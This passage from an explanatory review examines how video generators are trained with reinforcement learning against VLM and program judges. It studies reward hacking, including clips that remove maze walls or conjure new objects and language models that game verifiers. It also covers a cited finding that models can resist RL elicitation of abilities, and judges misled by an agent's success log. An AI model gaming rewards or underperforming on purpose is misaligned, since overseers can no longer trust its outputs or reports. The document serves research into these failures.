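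On a benchmark of videos from newer generators, VideoReward picked the video people preferred overall in 73.6 percent of the pairs with a clear winner, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version trained on ratings reached 70.2 percent. The ordinary Bradley–Terry version reached 72.6 percent, and adding ties and separate markers raised that by about a point. An older judge, VideoScore, reached 71.7 percent on short clips from early generators but only 50.2 percent on the newer videos. Preference-trained judges can evidently go out of date as generators improve.

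Overall preference is also a poor substitute for a specific check. When Lian and colleagues tested VideoReward on their own pass/fail labels, its accuracy for text match was about 49 percent. For physical plausibility and deformed subjects, it was 54 percent on videos from their own collection and 72 percent on videos from other generators. The competing judge in their comparison was trained on labels like those in the test, which probably put VideoReward at a disadvantage. They also found that pairwise labels are noisier than pass/fail labels. Five annotators agreed less often when comparing two videos than when passing or failing one, even after a correction for chance agreement (0.35 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

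Judges of this type are still used. *NoiseTilt* (2026) maximized VideoReward scores, and *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) trained its own judges from the newer Qwen3.5 model. Those judges give separate scores for the appearance and text match of images and videos.

A developer can ask a general VLM a specific question, such as whether the ball in the maze ever entered a wall, whereas VideoReward can only estimate how people would rate the clip's look, motion and match to the text. But nobody has fitted the general VLM's scores to human judgments of generated video, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. A specific question is also useful only if the VLM can work out the answer from the frames.

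### Right at both ends, wrong in between

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) tested that ability with puzzles whose correct answers a program can compute. In one, a ball sits under one of three cups and the video shows which cups swap places. In another, three switches flip on and off. The first frame reveals the starting state, each later frame shows one swap or flip without its result, and the last frame is covered. The judge receives a written sequence of states and must decide whether it matches the video. This test grades text against a video, while grading a generated clip checks a video against text, but both require comparing a description with frames.

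Some of the wrong sequences began in a visibly wrong state, such as the ball under the wrong cup. Others began and ended correctly and went wrong only in the middle. The researchers first used direct judgment, in which the model writes nothing and the score is the log-odds of the answer. They measured the win rate, which is how often the correct sequence outscored the wrong one (chance is 0.50). Win rates were 0.85 to 0.96 against sequences with a wrong start, but 0.46 to 0.58 against sequences that went wrong only in the middle. Qwen3-VL-32B's win rate on the cups fell from 0.94 to 0.50.

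These ranges cover six combinations of model and puzzle that met criteria set in advance. One criterion was a large drop, so the ranges show how bad the problem was where it clearly appeared, not how bad it was on average. GLM-4.5V, another open model, fell only from 0.77 to 0.61 on the switches and didn't qualify. No model qualified on a third puzzle, which involved a counter. The uncertainty is wide enough that some of the judges may have been slightly better than chance.

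When the researchers replaced the frames with a written list of the swaps or flips, the win rates against sequences with correct endpoints stayed between 0.53 and 0.66, so errors in reading the frames do not explain the drop. The judges had the list of events but failed to work out the state that each event produced.

A second test checked whether the judge's verdict depended on the video at all. Weng and Huang made 60 pairs of videos with identical first and last frames but different events between them. For both videos in a pair, the judge chose between the same two written sequences, each of which was correct for one of the videos. It got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly for both videos. Always choosing the same sequence would score zero, and independent guessing would score 25 percent.

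| Judge | Direct judgment | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 25% |

Under direct judgment, the models usually chose the same sequence for both videos, so their answers barely depended on the evidence. This doesn't show up in their accuracy on individual videos, which was about 50 percent and looks like guessing. Three of the four models did better when they could reason in writing. The reasoning itself mattered, because answers of up to eight tokens without it were no better than direct judgment. Some of the gain depended on labels printed in the frames. With only the positions of arrows to go by, the three successful models scored 85, 48 and 40 percent.

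This is a serious problem for a training program that reads a log-odds reward straight after the prompt, because it uses the judge in the mode where these models were weakest. The same models could often solve the puzzle if they wrote out the steps, but doing so takes more compute, which adds up when a judge must score every clip in every group.

### Reasoning helps less on natural video

Every event is obvious in the puzzle frames, but in ordinary video the judge first has to find it. Weng and Huang therefore used 400 natural videos, each with a true statement and two kinds of false statement. In one example, the true statement is that some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. One false statement is that the phone never appears, and the other is that the jars are fully visible when it does. The judge can reject the first just by detecting the phone, but to reject the second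 it has to check the jars at the right moment.

When all four models received the same instructions, written reasoning brought no significant gain on either kind of error. It lowered accuracy on denials by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL. The models often failed to find the event and then reasoned that it had never happened. In a related analysis, 396 of the 440 wrong answers Qwen gave after reasoning ended that way. GLM's built-in reasoning mode improved its accuracy on false details by 5.5 points, but its accuracy on denials fell by 19 points.

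A judge can also pass the easier test without the video. When the researchers removed it, InternVL still rejected 75 percent of the denials, compared with 87 percent with the video. Qwen's accuracy fell from 67 to 8 percent. InternVL's high score therefore came mostly from the text, presumably because a question about an event suggests that the event took place.

The test a developer uses to choose a judge matters. Weng and Huang compared eight combinations of model and answering method, and when they used the denial test to choose among them, they always got InternVL with direct judgment. On false details in videos not used for the selection, that judge scored 54.1 percent, while judges chosen on false details averaged 63.0 percent. The difference was 8.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.5 to 15.3.

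Qwen, which was better than InternVL at judging false details directly, was also better at choosing among answers. Another VLM wrote five answers to a question about each video, and each judge picked one. The first answer was correct 44 percent of the time, Qwen's pick about 53 percent, and InternVL's about 48 percent. False details were also a more realistic test than denials, since 73 of the 100 wrong answers that the researchers labeled by hand were false details and 3 were denials.

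### When the judge reads the log

In some video systems, a language model agent plans the shots, calls a video generator and asks a judge whether the result is acceptable. The judge may receive a log of the agent's actions along with the frames. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tests whether the log changes a judge's verdict on questions that can be answered only from the frames.

The test used 109 clips made with Wan2.2 from prompts with two events, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. The second event was visible in 50 clips and missing from 59. Each judge received 16 frames and had to classify whether the second event happened. Xu then added a log that listed either success or a different event, without changing the frames.

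| Judge | Failed clips accepted: no log | Failed clips accepted: log reports success | Correct clips accepted: no log | Correct clips accepted: log contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |
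| DeepSeek-V4 | 6% | 9% | 79% | 79% |

All three Qwen judges followed the log, and the largest was no less susceptible than the smallest. Telling them to use only the frames reduced their false-accept rates to between 41 and 63 percent, still far above their rates without a log. The log hardly affected the other four judges. DeepSeek-V4 judged from another model's description of the frames instead of the frames themselves. The evidence is more limited for GPT-5.5, which judged 67 clips, and for Claude Opus 5, which judged 26, only 10 of them failures. Although the log hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, a subtitle in the frames that described the missing event raised its false-accept rate from 12 to 27 percent.

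Xu explains the effect as a shift in log-odds. If the frames alone give log-odds $\ell$ and the log adds $w$, the probability of acceptance changes from $\sigma(\ell)$ to $\sigma(\ell+w)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. With $w=3$, a near miss with $\ell=-1.5$ goes from an 18 percent chance of acceptance to 82 percent, while a clear failure with $\ell=-6$ goes from 0.2 to 5 percent. This explanation fits a control experiment with real videos, where the false claim concerned an entirely different action and a supportive log had little effect, particularly on the two newer Qwen models. A contradictory log still made all three Qwen judges reject most correct clips.

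If the log shifted the log-odds of every clip in a group by the same amount, group-relative advantages would cancel the shift. They wouldn't cancel it if the judge gave yes/no verdicts, or if the log affected some clips more than others. An agent that regenerates only rejected clips doesn't get this correction. In a simulation with 36 failed clips, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72 percent of the failures immediately, even though the log contained only the plan and a report that the video tool had run successfully. The accepted clips were never regenerated, so an agent that honestly regenerated every rejected clip still ended with only 28 percent of its videos correct, while the judge passed them all. Showing the judge only the frames raised the share of correct videos to 86 percent.

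A stronger judge can also inherit a weaker one's mistakes. Given the plain log, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25 percent of the failures. When Xu added the 8B model's verdict to the log, it accepted 69 percent.

### What a judge can see at a glance

Locating errors in generated clips is difficult even without misleading text. Yadav, Kurian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos*, used clips in which people had labelled the time and nature of each error, such as an object passing through a wall. They searched automatically for better ways to select frames, question a pretrained VLM and combine its answers. Their best method had an average F1 score of 0.234, compared with 0.173 for the strongest existing method. A score of 1 would mean finding every error with no false alarms. A detection counted only if its timing and explanation together matched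 the human label closely enough, so a VLM could flag a real error and still get no credit.

Most of these failures involve events between the obvious moments of a clip. A single frame can show whether the picture is sharp, whether a mug is present or where the ball ends up. But a judge has to find the right frames and track changes across them to tell whether the woman drank or which route the ball took. Weng and Huang's judges seem to have made little use of frame order on natural video, since shuffling the frames changed their direct accuracy by at most 5.6 points. Xu's near misses suggest that some judges rely on the accompanying text when the frames leave them unsure.

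Stronger models may make fewer errors of this kind, as the closed models did with the logs, but Weng and Huang tested only mid-sized open models. All the judges in these experiments were frozen, and the researchers did not train a video generator against them. The results therefore show mistakes that a generator could exploit, but not how readily it would learn to exploit them during training.

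## What reinforcement learning has drawn out of generative models

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that a generator makes, so its results depend on what the generator could already do as well as on the verifier. For video, the best evidence about this starting ability comes from two 2025 studies that tested commercial models with prompts alone and reached rather different conclusions.

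### What prompting shows

Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the eight-second clip it made solved the task. They analyzed 18,384 clips across 62 qualitative and 7 quantitative tasks, from outlining edges in a photograph to solving mazes. For each qualitative task, they made 12 clips and did the grading themselves. They treated any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable.

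On several quantitative tasks they report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 had a pass@10 of 78 percent, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. If every maze were equally hard, a model could reach 78 percent by succeeding in about one attempt in seven. A model with that success rate is far from dependable, but it succeeds often enough to give RL plenty to reinforce.

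Prompts also made a large difference. When Veo 3 had to complete a pattern symmetrically, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on simple shapes and by 64 on random patterns, with one attempt each. Veo 3 separated the objects in a picture better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. One would expect such differences if the model has abilities that a single fixed prompt would miss.

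Some of the successes are weaker evidence than others. Wiedemer and colleagues think that the interface's prompt rewriter, not the video model, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But a language model working alone from the picture couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. Success over repeated attempts is also weak evidence when a task has few possible answers. In their visual analogies, a random guess is right a third of the time, so ten guesses would include a correct one 98 percent of the time. With a single attempt, Veo 3 did well on analogies about color and size but scored below chance on reflections and rotations.

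Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, were more sceptical. They wrote 59 prompts in 12 categories and made six clips for each prompt. Veo 3 sometimes followed short paths with few branches, but it almost always failed on long paths with many branches. It also tended to work around difficulties rather than solve them. In one task, it generated a new cucumber instead of handling the one in the scene.

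Guo and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM, score six video models from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The overall averages ran from 0.64 for Kling-v1 to 1.72 for Sora 2. No model averaged more than 0.59 for following the instruction. Kling-v1 had the highest score for visual stability, at 2.43, despite being the worst model overall. Small differences between the models mean little, because there were few prompts and the VLM scored each clip without first working through it in writing, but the gap between the scores for stability and for following the instruction is much larger.

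The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure success differently. Wiedemer and colleagues mostly test whether a model can succeed at least once, whereas Guo and colleagues average over every attempt. A model that solves a maze one time in seven looks capable on the first measure and poor on the second. In principle, RL could close that gap by raising the share of attempts that succeed.

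### Training with rule-based checkers

Mazes are a good place to try this because a program can check the result. In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues used Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video model with 5 billion parameters. They took a version that already had SFT on maze demonstrations and trained it further with Flow-GRPO, using groups of eight clips. They trained a separate model for each of five puzzle types: regular grids, irregular mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, trap fields with areas to avoid, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

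The reward combined the exact-match, precision and fidelity terms described earlier. Without the fidelity term, a generator could score well by removing walls partway through the clip.

The original Wan model never exactly matched the optimal route on any of the five types. The next table compares the SFT model with the RL-trained one.

| Puzzle | Exact match: SFT | Exact match: RL | Goal reached: SFT | Goal reached: RL |
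|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Trap field | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Exact match rose by 29.1 points on 3D mazes and 51.4 on trap fields, but fell by 9 points on irregular mazes. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/72, so there were probably about 72 test puzzles of each type. A 9-point fall would then be six or seven mazes, which could be chance, but the two gains are too large for that.

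RL taught the model to take the optimal route through the mazes more often, which is what it was rewarded for, but the share of clips that reached the exit barely changed.

An all-or-nothing reward can work well when the model already succeeds a third of the time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on regular mazes, training on exact match alone raised the success rate from 33.3 to 58.3 percent, and adding the precision term raised it only to 61.1. These results don't really support their argument that exact match alone is too sparse a reward to help much.

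The new skill carried over to some types of unfamiliar maze much better than to others. After training only on easy 3D mazes, the RL model matched the optimal route on 91.7 percent of hard ones, compared with 4.2 percent for the SFT model. On hard irregular mazes, the SFT model did better, with 54.2 percent compared with 20.8 percent for the RL model.

Changing the visual texture was a harder test. On trap fields with unseen textures, the RL model's exact-match score fell from 90.3 percent to zero, and the share of clips in which it reached the goal fell from 100 percent to 1.4 percent. The model had evidently learned to avoid only traps that looked a certain way. On 3D mazes with new textures, it still scored 79.2 percent, well above the SFT model. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical RL results for two different unseen textures on every task, which suggests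 a copying error in one column.

A weighted reward can rise even when one of its components gets worse, as in Sokoban. Exact match rose from 4.2 to 30.6 percent, but the score for keeping the puzzle's background fixed fell from 94.1 to 73.0. With the training weights, the rise in exact match adds about 0.08 to the reward, while the fall in the background score subtracts about 0.04.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to generate video of a robot's view as it moves toward a target. The reference for each example was a video from a robot steered by a person, rather than a list of correct moves. A frozen vision network turned the frames of the generated and reference videos into vectors. The reward measured how similar the vectors were, whether the motion progressed at the same pace, and how well the first and last frames matched. After training, the routes implied by the model's videos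 were about half as far from the true routes as before. This kind of reward needs a reference video for every training example, so it has the same data problem as SFT.

Zhu and colleagues compare RL with SFT more carefully. For VideoRLVR, they used the same 5-billion-parameter Wan model and three puzzles: mazes, Sokoban and FlowFree, in which the player joins pairs of colored dots with paths that fill the grid without crossing. They trained on 10,000 examples of each puzzle and tested on 1,000. They first made five passes through the data with SFT, then either made five more or switched to RL for one pass.

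| Puzzles solved | SFT, 5 passes | SFT, 10 passes | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

RL added 6.1, 5.5 and 3.2 points to the starting model's scores. Because any further training might have helped, the middle column gives the results of more imitation training. That accounted for almost half of the gain on mazes but did nothing on the two harder puzzles. RL helped on those puzzles, although the model still failed on more than nine in ten.

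For FlowFree and Sokoban, the reward gave partial credit, for example for keeping the colored dots in place or making legal moves. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only complete success, the maze score still rose to 72.9 percent after 1,000 training steps, but the FlowFree score stayed at about 2.5 percent. At a 2.4 percent success rate, at least two-thirds of the groups of 16 clips would contain no success, giving the model nothing to learn from.

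Zhu and colleagues also report a score of 60.2 on a broad set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, against 26.2 for the baseline, CogVideoX1.5, a different video model of similar size. Without a score for the SFT model, we can't tell how much of that difference came from RL.

### Eliciting or adding ability

Both projects needed SFT first. When Liu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Wan model, it still had no exact matches on regular mazes and reached the goal in 2.8 percent of clips, down from 6.9 percent before training. The original model almost never got far enough along a route to earn a useful reward. The SFT demonstrations therefore taught it something, though part of that may have been just the form of a maze-solving clip, with a still camera and one moving ball.

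Whether the RL stage then added anything new depends on what the SFT model could have done with many attempts. Language-model researchers have studied this question in more detail, since text is much cheaper to sample than video. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them includes at least one correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is about 78 percent.

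Suppose that a base model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After RL, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

With one attempt the RL model looks almost three times as good, but with eight or more the base model solves more problems. This loss is plausible because, in groups of eight answers, all eight attempts at problem B will fail about 85 percent of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. Meanwhile, success on problems like A makes the model's answers less varied in general.

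Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models when they compared open language models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

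A model with 128 attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 solved problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. The researchers conclude that RL made existing solutions easier to find and did not create new ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

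Other researchers dispute how general this is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies more favorable to RL, including work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. But in the paper's own experiments with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

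In a different procedure, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find those that the model solved rarely or not at all. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 such problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them before running ordinary RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models' average. This is a large effect for so few worked solutions, but it isn't evidence that RL alone adds ability, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model wasn't finding.

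Even a rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that RL added an ability, because Li and Liu's dividing line depends on how many attempts are counted. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@256 of only 23 percent on it, so RL that made this solution common would seem to have added an ability the model already had. The models in these studies were also fairly small, and neither result puts a limit on what much longer training could achieve.

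On this view, much of the improvement in the video models looks like elicitation from the SFT model. Wan-R1 reached the exit no more often than before, but it took the best route more often. Repeated sampling from the SFT model might also match VideoRLVR's improvement on FlowFree, from 2.4 to 7.9 percent. If every puzzle were equally hard, four attempts per puzzle would solve about 9 percent of them. The figure would be lower if the SFT model's successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles.

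Wan-R1's rise from 4.2 to 91.7 percent success on hard 3D mazes is more difficult to explain this way, because it came after training on easy mazes only. Liu and colleagues sampled their RL model up to 16 times on each irregular maze and found that extra attempts kept helping, with smaller gains after eight. But they don't describe giving the SFT model the same number of attempts, which is the important comparison. Relative to the original Wan model, the fairest description is that demonstrations taught a skill and RL made it more reliable.

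Failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, either. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model may resist RL's attempts to elicit an ability, although supervised training quickly recovered it.

### From detailed descriptions to short instructions

Most tasks people give a video model have no program to check them. In *World Model Self-Distillation* (June 2026), Stapf and colleagues combined a VLM judge with a source of guidance that needs no demonstration videos. They started from the observation that video generators often do well when a prompt describes every movement and badly when it gives only a goal. For example, a generator may fail when told to press a bicycle's brake lever, but succeed when the prompt describes the right hand reaching for the handlebar, the fingers closing around the lever and the lever moving inward.

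The method uses two copies of the same video model. Both receive the opening picture, but the Demonstrator also gets a detailed description of the solution, while the Executor gets only the short instruction. The Demonstrator stays frozen while the Executor learns to produce similar results.

A VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote both the tasks and the descriptions. Stapf and colleagues collected 20,000 images from video games and real scenes, and the VLM proposed eight tasks, with solutions, for each image. Filtering left 146,440 training tasks, none of which had to be filmed.

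During training, the Executor makes a clip from the short instruction. At each noise level, the program also calculates the velocity that the Demonstrator would predict from the same partly denoised latent. If $c_E$ is the picture with the instruction and $c_D$ is the picture with the description, the gap between them is

$$d_t=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c_E)-v_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c_D)\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ are the Executor's weights and $\theta'$ the Demonstrator's. The training program uses this gap twice. Its negative, added up over the whole clip, is part of the reward, so clips that the Demonstrator would have made in a similar way become more likely. It is also a separate loss, called the anchor, which directly moves each of the Executor's predictions toward the Demonstrator's. An ordinary reference model sees the same prompt as the model in training and can only hold it in place. The Demonstrator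 sees a better prompt, so staying close to it also pulls the Executor toward the solution.

The versions that compared the two models on latents the Executor itself produced continued to improve, while an alternative that used only the Demonstrator's latents stopped improving after about 60 training steps. This may be because a model that never trains on its own mistakes doesn't learn to recover from them.

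Imitation alone gives no systematic way to surpass the Demonstrator, so Stapf and colleagues added RL. Qwen3.5-27B judged whether each clip completed the task, and the reward was the log-odds of "yes". When they used this task reward alone, objects began to appear and disappear without physical reason. One instruction told the game character Lara Croft to stand in front of an arch, and the generator produced a new arch behind her. Another task was to aim a weapon at a doorway, and a doorway appeared.

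The judge's prompt already ruled out such solutions by requiring that the outcome involve objects present in earlier frames and be physically realistic. The judge evidently gave those conditions too little weight when a single question covered the whole task. Stapf and colleagues added a second question, only about visual quality and consistency over time, with instructions to fail clips in which things teleport or suddenly appear. They show clips in which this consistency reward prevented the problem, but they don't measure how often it did.

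They also found that training on clips generated with less compute increased the risk of reward hacking, because the judge needed clear visual evidence. Flow-GRPO's rough ten-step images had worked well as training samples, but a VLM may need more detail to judge whether a hand touched a lever.

In the main experiment, the reward weights were 0.5 for the task, 0.225 for consistency, 0.225 for PickScore (a model of people's preferences among images), and 0.05 for agreement with the Demonstrator. The generator was a version of LTX-2 that needs only eight denoising steps. The Executor made 24 clips for each task. The next table gives the results on 200 new tasks, as judged by a VLM.

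| Generator and prompt | Task completed | Correct agent acted | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 with the short instruction | 28.5% | 39.1% | 69.4% |
| LTX-2 with a detailed description | 49.5% | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Trained Executor with the short instruction | 60.5% | 69.1% | 88.2% |

The second row is, in effect, the Demonstrator, where a better prompt accounts for a 21-point improvement without training. The Executor gained another 11 points, or 22 more tasks out of 200. The improvement was largest for navigation, from 31.1 to 75.6 percent, and object interaction, from 17.6 to 55.9 percent. For combat actions, it was only two more tasks out of 22.

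The anchor helped sustain these gains. RL without it did about as well for the first 50 training steps and then leveled off. An anchor weight of about 0.01 gave the best average score. At lower weights the Demonstrator gave too little guidance, and at higher weights imitation outweighed the reward. Several variations failed. Training became unstable when the Demonstrator shared the Executor's changing weights or when the two models were trained in alternation. Another distillation method, which matches the overall distribution of clips, consistently diverged.

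Ordinary SFT did no better than the untrained model. Stapf and colleagues labeled existing videos with tasks and fine-tuned a slower version of LTX-2 on them, and its task score fell from 31.5 to 29.2 percent. They suspect that the automatic labels were too simple and repetitive, with many tasks like "walk forward". The result is therefore better evidence about those labels than about SFT with good demonstrations.

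The main improvement, from 28.5 to 60.5 percent, is based on a VLM's grades. Stapf and colleagues don't name that VLM, and they report no human check of the result. The benchmark questions are also very close to those used in training, especially the ones about realism, so a generator that had learned to score well with the training VLM might score well with the benchmark VLM for the same reasons.

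In a second experiment, 25 steps of training HunyuanVideo-1.5 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge raised the task score from 46.4 to 57.4 percent. If one VLM graded the whole benchmark, it can't have been the training judge in both experiments, so at least one of the two gains appeared under a judge that the generator had not trained against. That is somewhat reassuring, but the two judges could still share blind spots, particularly if both belong to the Qwen family.

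On DreamGen, a robotics benchmark, training with this method raised LTX-2's score for handling new objects from 20 to 70 percent. Cosmos, a competing model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on robot videos, scored 62 percent, but it remained ahead on new behaviors and new environments. The trained LTX-2 could plan a plausible action, but it had no information about how a particular robot looks and moves beyond what the first frame showed.

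On a set of long, abstract visual puzzles, the average score rose only from 59.9 to 61.3 percent. Stapf and colleagues found smaller improvements when the Demonstrator couldn't produce a coherent solution. The video model could already show a hand squeezing a lever, and the VLM's descriptions taught it which movements a short instruction calls for, so the result is part elicitation and part teaching. Where even a detailed description doesn't lead to a good clip, there is much less to elicit.

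## Why training finds the judge's mistakes

RL increases the share of outputs that the judge accepts, including failures it accepts by mistake. The fraction of accepted outputs that are failures depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the generator succeeds.

### When most rewarded clips are failures

Suppose 5 percent of a generator's clips complete the task, and the judge passes 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures. Out of 1,000 clips, the judge passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. So 95 of the 140 rewarded clips, or 68 percent, are failures, even though the judge classifies 90 percent of all clips correctly.

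Let $s$ be the success rate, $t$ the share of successes that pass and $f$ the share of failures that pass, known as the false-positive rate. The share of failures among the rewarded clips is then

$$q=\frac{f(1-s)}{ts+f(1-s)}.$$

With $t$ at 90 percent, this gives:

| Clips that succeed | Failures among rewarded clips if 10% of failures pass | Failures among rewarded clips if 0.5% of failures pass |
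|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 31% | 2% |
| 5% | 68% | 10% |
| 1% | 92% | 35% |

The judge's false positives matter more than the successes it misses. At a 5 percent success rate, eliminating missed successes would lower the share of rewarded clips that are failures only from 68 to 66 percent. False positives matter most for rare abilities, which are the ones developers most want to elicit. After SFT, the video model in VideoRLVR solved 2.4 percent of its FlowFree puzzles. A program checked those puzzles, but if the 10-percent judge above had checked them, about 82 percent of the rewarded clips would have been failures.

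Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of selection in VLMs that had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One of the rewards they trained with scored only the form of the response and favored refusals. A much larger VLM that was not used in that training classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking. The share was higher among outputs that earned more reward than the SFT model's response to the same question.

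Rule-based checkers also have false positives, which are more common on hard tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones travel east. The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. Across all the models, the researchers counted 40 such shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They also trained two copies of one model, one rewarded by this checker and the other by a stricter check that renames the trains. A gap opened between the scores from the two checks for the first copy, but stayed near zero for the second.

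### Scattered mistakes and repeatable ones

Even if most rewarded clips are failures, training may still improve the generator. In the example above, any given success has a 90 percent chance of a reward. If the mistakes fall at random, any given failure has a 10 percent chance, so training still favors success. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, express this as

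$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R]=f+(t-f)R,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $f$. The useful signal shrinks to $t-f$, here 0.8 of its full size, but keeps its direction.

Suppose another judge has the same error rates, but it always passes the tenth of failures in which an object glides smoothly to the wrong place and rejects all other failures. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of clip by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is that kind's average score, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100 percent.

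| Rounds of training | Scattered mistakes: clips that succeed | Scattered mistakes: clips that pass | Blind spot: clips that succeed | Blind spot: clips that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 74% | 69% | 23% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 16% | 98% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 90% | 7% | 99% |

When the judge has the blind spot, the success rate rises at first because successes and gliding clips both replace ordinary failures. Once the ordinary failures are nearly gone, gliding clips replace successes, because the judge passes every gliding clip but only nine in ten successes. A developer who saw only the pass rates would prefer the second judge.

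This model treats every kind of clip separately, but in a neural network, an update from one prompt also changes the outputs for others. That probably favors exploits, because a smooth glide to the exit looks much the same in every maze, while a correct clip needs a different route for each. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested the idea with a language model and a verifier that accepted the correct answer plus certain wrong ones. At a fixed false-positive rate, hacking rose as more prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

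The effect on training also depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums with decimals and planted errors in an otherwise exact verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular polite opening, the model learned to include it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. When the verifier accepted any answer that mentioned a particular programming language, the model learned to write imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

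Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for the share $q$ to grow. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the changes in weights that would most increase the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted failures and rejected outputs. The share of accepted failures grows when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

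The left-hand term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs to rejected ones also favors accepted failures over correct outputs. The term with $q$ is never negative, and it grows as accepted failures become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when $q$ started at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 percent, and fell from the outset when it started at 50 percent. These thresholds would differ in other tasks, but they suggest that a developer should worry about a starting share of 68 percent.

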